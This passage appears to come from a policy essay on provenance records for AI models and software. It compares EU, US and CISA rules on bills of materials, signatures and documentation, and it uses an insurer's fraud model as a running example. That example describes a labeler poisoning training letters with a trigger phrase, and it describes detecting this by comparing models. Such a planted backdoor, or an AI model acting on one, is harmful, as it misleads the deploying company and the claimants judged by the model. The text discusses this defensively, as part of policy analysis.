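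Its advice on contracts may be the most useful part for the insurer. It suggests audit rights, limits on a supplier's use of customer data for training, and clear terms on who is responsible for what. The vendor of the claims letters could agree to let the insurer inspect its labelling. The advice doesn't help with the laboratory that made the base model, because the insurer has no contract with it.

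The guide also suggests training several models on different parts of the data and comparing them. If one labeler had poisoned some letters, a model trained without that labeler's work should score letters containing the trigger phrase differently from the others. The insurer would notice the difference only if it tested letters with that phrase. The guide warns that this method may be too costly for less risky systems.

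The other document is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US cybersecurity agency published on 29 July 2026 with partners in more than a dozen countries. It replaces a list from 2021. Each component should now have a hash, and the author should sign the whole SBOM. The SBOM should also cover each component's own components, whereas the old version required only the top layer. Authors also have to distinguish information they don't know from information they are withholding.

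Despite its title, the document creates no new requirements. It applies to AI systems, because they are software, but adds nothing specific to them and refers readers to the G7's separate list for AI. The document defines a component's hash as the hash of an *executable* file and lets authors leave out files that contain no code. A safetensors file contains only numbers, so a supplier could follow the general list fully and never mention the model's weights or its training data.

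### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI, and its strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed many of these rules, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for systems with listed sensitive uses, including hiring and credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates.

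Three groups of articles concern data and model provenance. Article 10 covers the data that developers use to train and test a high-risk system. RGPD's reproduction of the text, *Article 10 Data and data governance*, lists the data's origin and how it was collected among the things a developer must manage.

The European Commission's *Article 15*, which covers cybersecurity, requires measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data or pre-trained components. It doesn't mention hashes or signatures, so the law leaves open whether a developer has to sign anything.

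The documentation rules are in Articles 11 and 13 and in an annex. ADVISORI's *Training data, bias detection and data quality for high-risk AI systems* explains that records about data belong in the system's technical file, which the developer must keep ready for inspection by market surveillance authorities. These are the national bodies that check whether products follow EU rules.

A company that follows an official EU technical standard can presume that it meets the matching legal requirement. But the standards bodies missed their deadlines of April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. The rest were still in development, so for now developers have to guess what counts as appropriate protection against poisoning.

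Separate rules have applied to general-purpose models, such as large language models, since August 2025. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53* states that the makers of these models must document each model's training, testing and evaluation and give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. They must also give information to companies that build on the model, although activeMind.legal's *Article 53* shows that this duty comes with protection for trade secrets.

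INNOQ's *Article 53* summarises a large exception to the documentation duties, which exempts open-source models unless they pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. Makers of exempt models must still publish a summary of the training data. The models that people download most freely and pass on most often may therefore have the least required documentation.

If the insurer's fraud model counted as high-risk, the insurer would have to document the claims letters, which it can do. It would also have to protect against poisoned pre-trained components, even though the laboratory that made its base model might owe it no technical documentation. The list of high-risk uses includes pricing for life and health insurance, so a model that only flags suspicious claims may fall outside it. Fine-tuning the base model would not normally add much to the insurer's duties. The European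 Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies that modify a general-purpose model do not automatically take on all of its maker's duties.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU that connects to a device or network. CISA notes that the Act requires manufacturers to include a software bill of materials in their technical documentation. This duty is firmer than anything in CISA's own document, but the bill goes into a file for the authorities, and customers may never see it.

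The EU Cyber Resilience Act takes effect in stages. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* reports that since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and any flaw in their products that attackers are exploiting. The rules on the products themselves apply from December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to assess each product, declare that it conforms and keep the documentation for at least ten years, according to Matheson's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act*. National authorities will enforce the rules, and Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel* adds that some security-sensitive products may need assessment by an outside body before they go on sale.

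Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that a product on the market before 11 December 2027 generally falls under the act only if its manufacturer substantially modifies it later. The reporting duty is an exception and covers older products even if the manufacturer no longer supports them. But a manufacturer has to report only the problems it knows about and need not search older products for others.

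The insurer's fraud model is not for sale, so the act shouldn't apply to it directly. It will apply to much of the commercial software around the model, but suppliers may not be ready. *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026), by Greenbone, which sells security scanners, cites a survey by OpenSSF and Linux Foundation Research in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the act, up from the year before. Companies' answers about their own governance deserve some caution when so many don't know the rules they will have to follow.

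### Looser rules in the United States

The US government, by contrast, has loosened its rules. Before using certain software, federal agencies used to have to get a form in which the producer vouched for its own security practices. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, withdrew that requirement on 23 January 2026.

OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) still requires each agency to keep a complete inventory of its software and hardware. Agencies may keep using the old form, and they may require suppliers by contract to provide a bill of materials on request. For a cloud platform, that bill should describe the running environment. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026), expects suppliers to face different demands from different agencies instead of one standard.

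Some American rules remain binding. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, gives the example of medical devices. Since March 2023, companies applying to sell a device with cybersecurity risks have had to submit a software bill of materials, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may refuse to accept an application if the bill is deficient. The requirement would cover such a device if it contained an AI model.

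| Rule | Who is bound | What they owe | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | The system's developer | A technical file that covers the origin of the data, and protection against poisoning | National market surveillance authorities |
| AI Act, general-purpose models (since August 2025) | The model's maker, with an exception for most open-source models | Documentation on request, and information for companies that build on the model | The AI Office |
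| Cyber Resilience Act (reports since September 2026, the rest from December 2027) | Manufacturers of connected products | Incident reports, then a bill of materials and a declaration of conformity | National authorities, and outside assessors for some products |
| OMB memo (since January 2026) | Federal agencies | An inventory, with supplier records only if a contract requires them | Each agency |
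| US medical device law (since March 2023) | Companies that apply to sell a device | A software bill of materials | The FDA, before the sale |

The FDA always reviews the record before a product reaches anyone. Most of the other authorities in this table can ask for a record but may never do so.

### The case for mandatory records

The best argument for requiring signatures is that voluntary signing has failed wherever researchers have measured it. On Maven Central, which requires signatures, 97% of files are signed, compared with 1% or less on the three registries where signing is optional. Signing on those three stayed rare despite attacks, standards and official advice.

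There is also an economic reason to expect this. The publisher of a model does the work of documenting it, but most of the benefit goes to people downstream, such as the insurer, who can't demand a record from a laboratory they don't pay. These records have to be kept before an attack happens. Morgan Lewis points out that companies without them may struggle afterwards to work out which of their products contain the bad component.

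The Maven example doesn't fully apply to legislation, however, because a registry can automatically refuse unsigned files at every upload, while a law usually relies on occasional inspections. A law may therefore produce good paperwork without changing what anyone deploys. The evidence supports compulsory signing at the hubs more strongly than a new statute.

### Cost, secrecy and unread paperwork

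*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) cites a European Commission estimate that complying with the whole act costs an extra €23,850 to €40,400 for each of certain high-risk systems. Record-keeping is only part of that cost. A large insurer could afford this for one fraud model, but it would be a serious expense for a start-up with several products. Very little of the money would go on computing, since the prototype platform AIBoMGen needed less than half a second to write and sign its records. Most of the cost is the staff time needed to write descriptions of data, risks and limitations.

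*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendment was largely cosmetic because it gave developers more time without fixing the problem. The second point seems right about the missing standards. If they are still unfinished in December 2027, developers will have to pay for compliance without knowing what it requires.

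Trade secrets are a real concern, because competitors can learn a lot about how a laboratory built its model from a list of its datasets. Lawmakers can often limit this risk by having companies give the record to a regulator in confidence, as the AI Act does for general-purpose models. Companies sometimes object even to that. According to Morgan Lewis, the first draft of an American rule on connected vehicles would have made importers and manufacturers file bills of materials with the government. Officials dropped this requirement after comments about how sensitive the information was. Companies now certify that they have checked their supply chains and keep the evidence in case the government asks for it.

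The most damaging objection is that nobody verifies the paperwork. OMB complained that the old federal requirement imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" and put compliance ahead of real security. Its memo offers no figures to support this, but a form in which suppliers vouch for themselves is easy to criticise. CISA says that checking whether a bill of materials is accurate and complete is outside the scope of its list. Allan Friedman, who led CISA's work on bills of materials until July 2025, told Infosecurity Magazine in *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* that he liked much of the G7's list for AI, but that many of its parts are hard to measure or even to define consistently across organisations.

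A buyer's computer can check a file's hash, the publisher's signature and the exact version of the base model in seconds, every time the model starts, and a hub can refuse uploads that lack them. But a company's account of how carefully it selected its data means little unless an auditor examines the data, and auditors can do that for only a small number of systems. Regulators could reasonably require hashes, signatures and base-model versions from every commercial publisher of models, and accounts of data selection only where they are prepared to pay for inspections.

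Such a rule would make it harder to swap a file or impersonate a publisher, if users ran the checks. But it would not have caught the vendor's 90 mislabeled letters, because the insurer would have hashed and signed them along with the rest.
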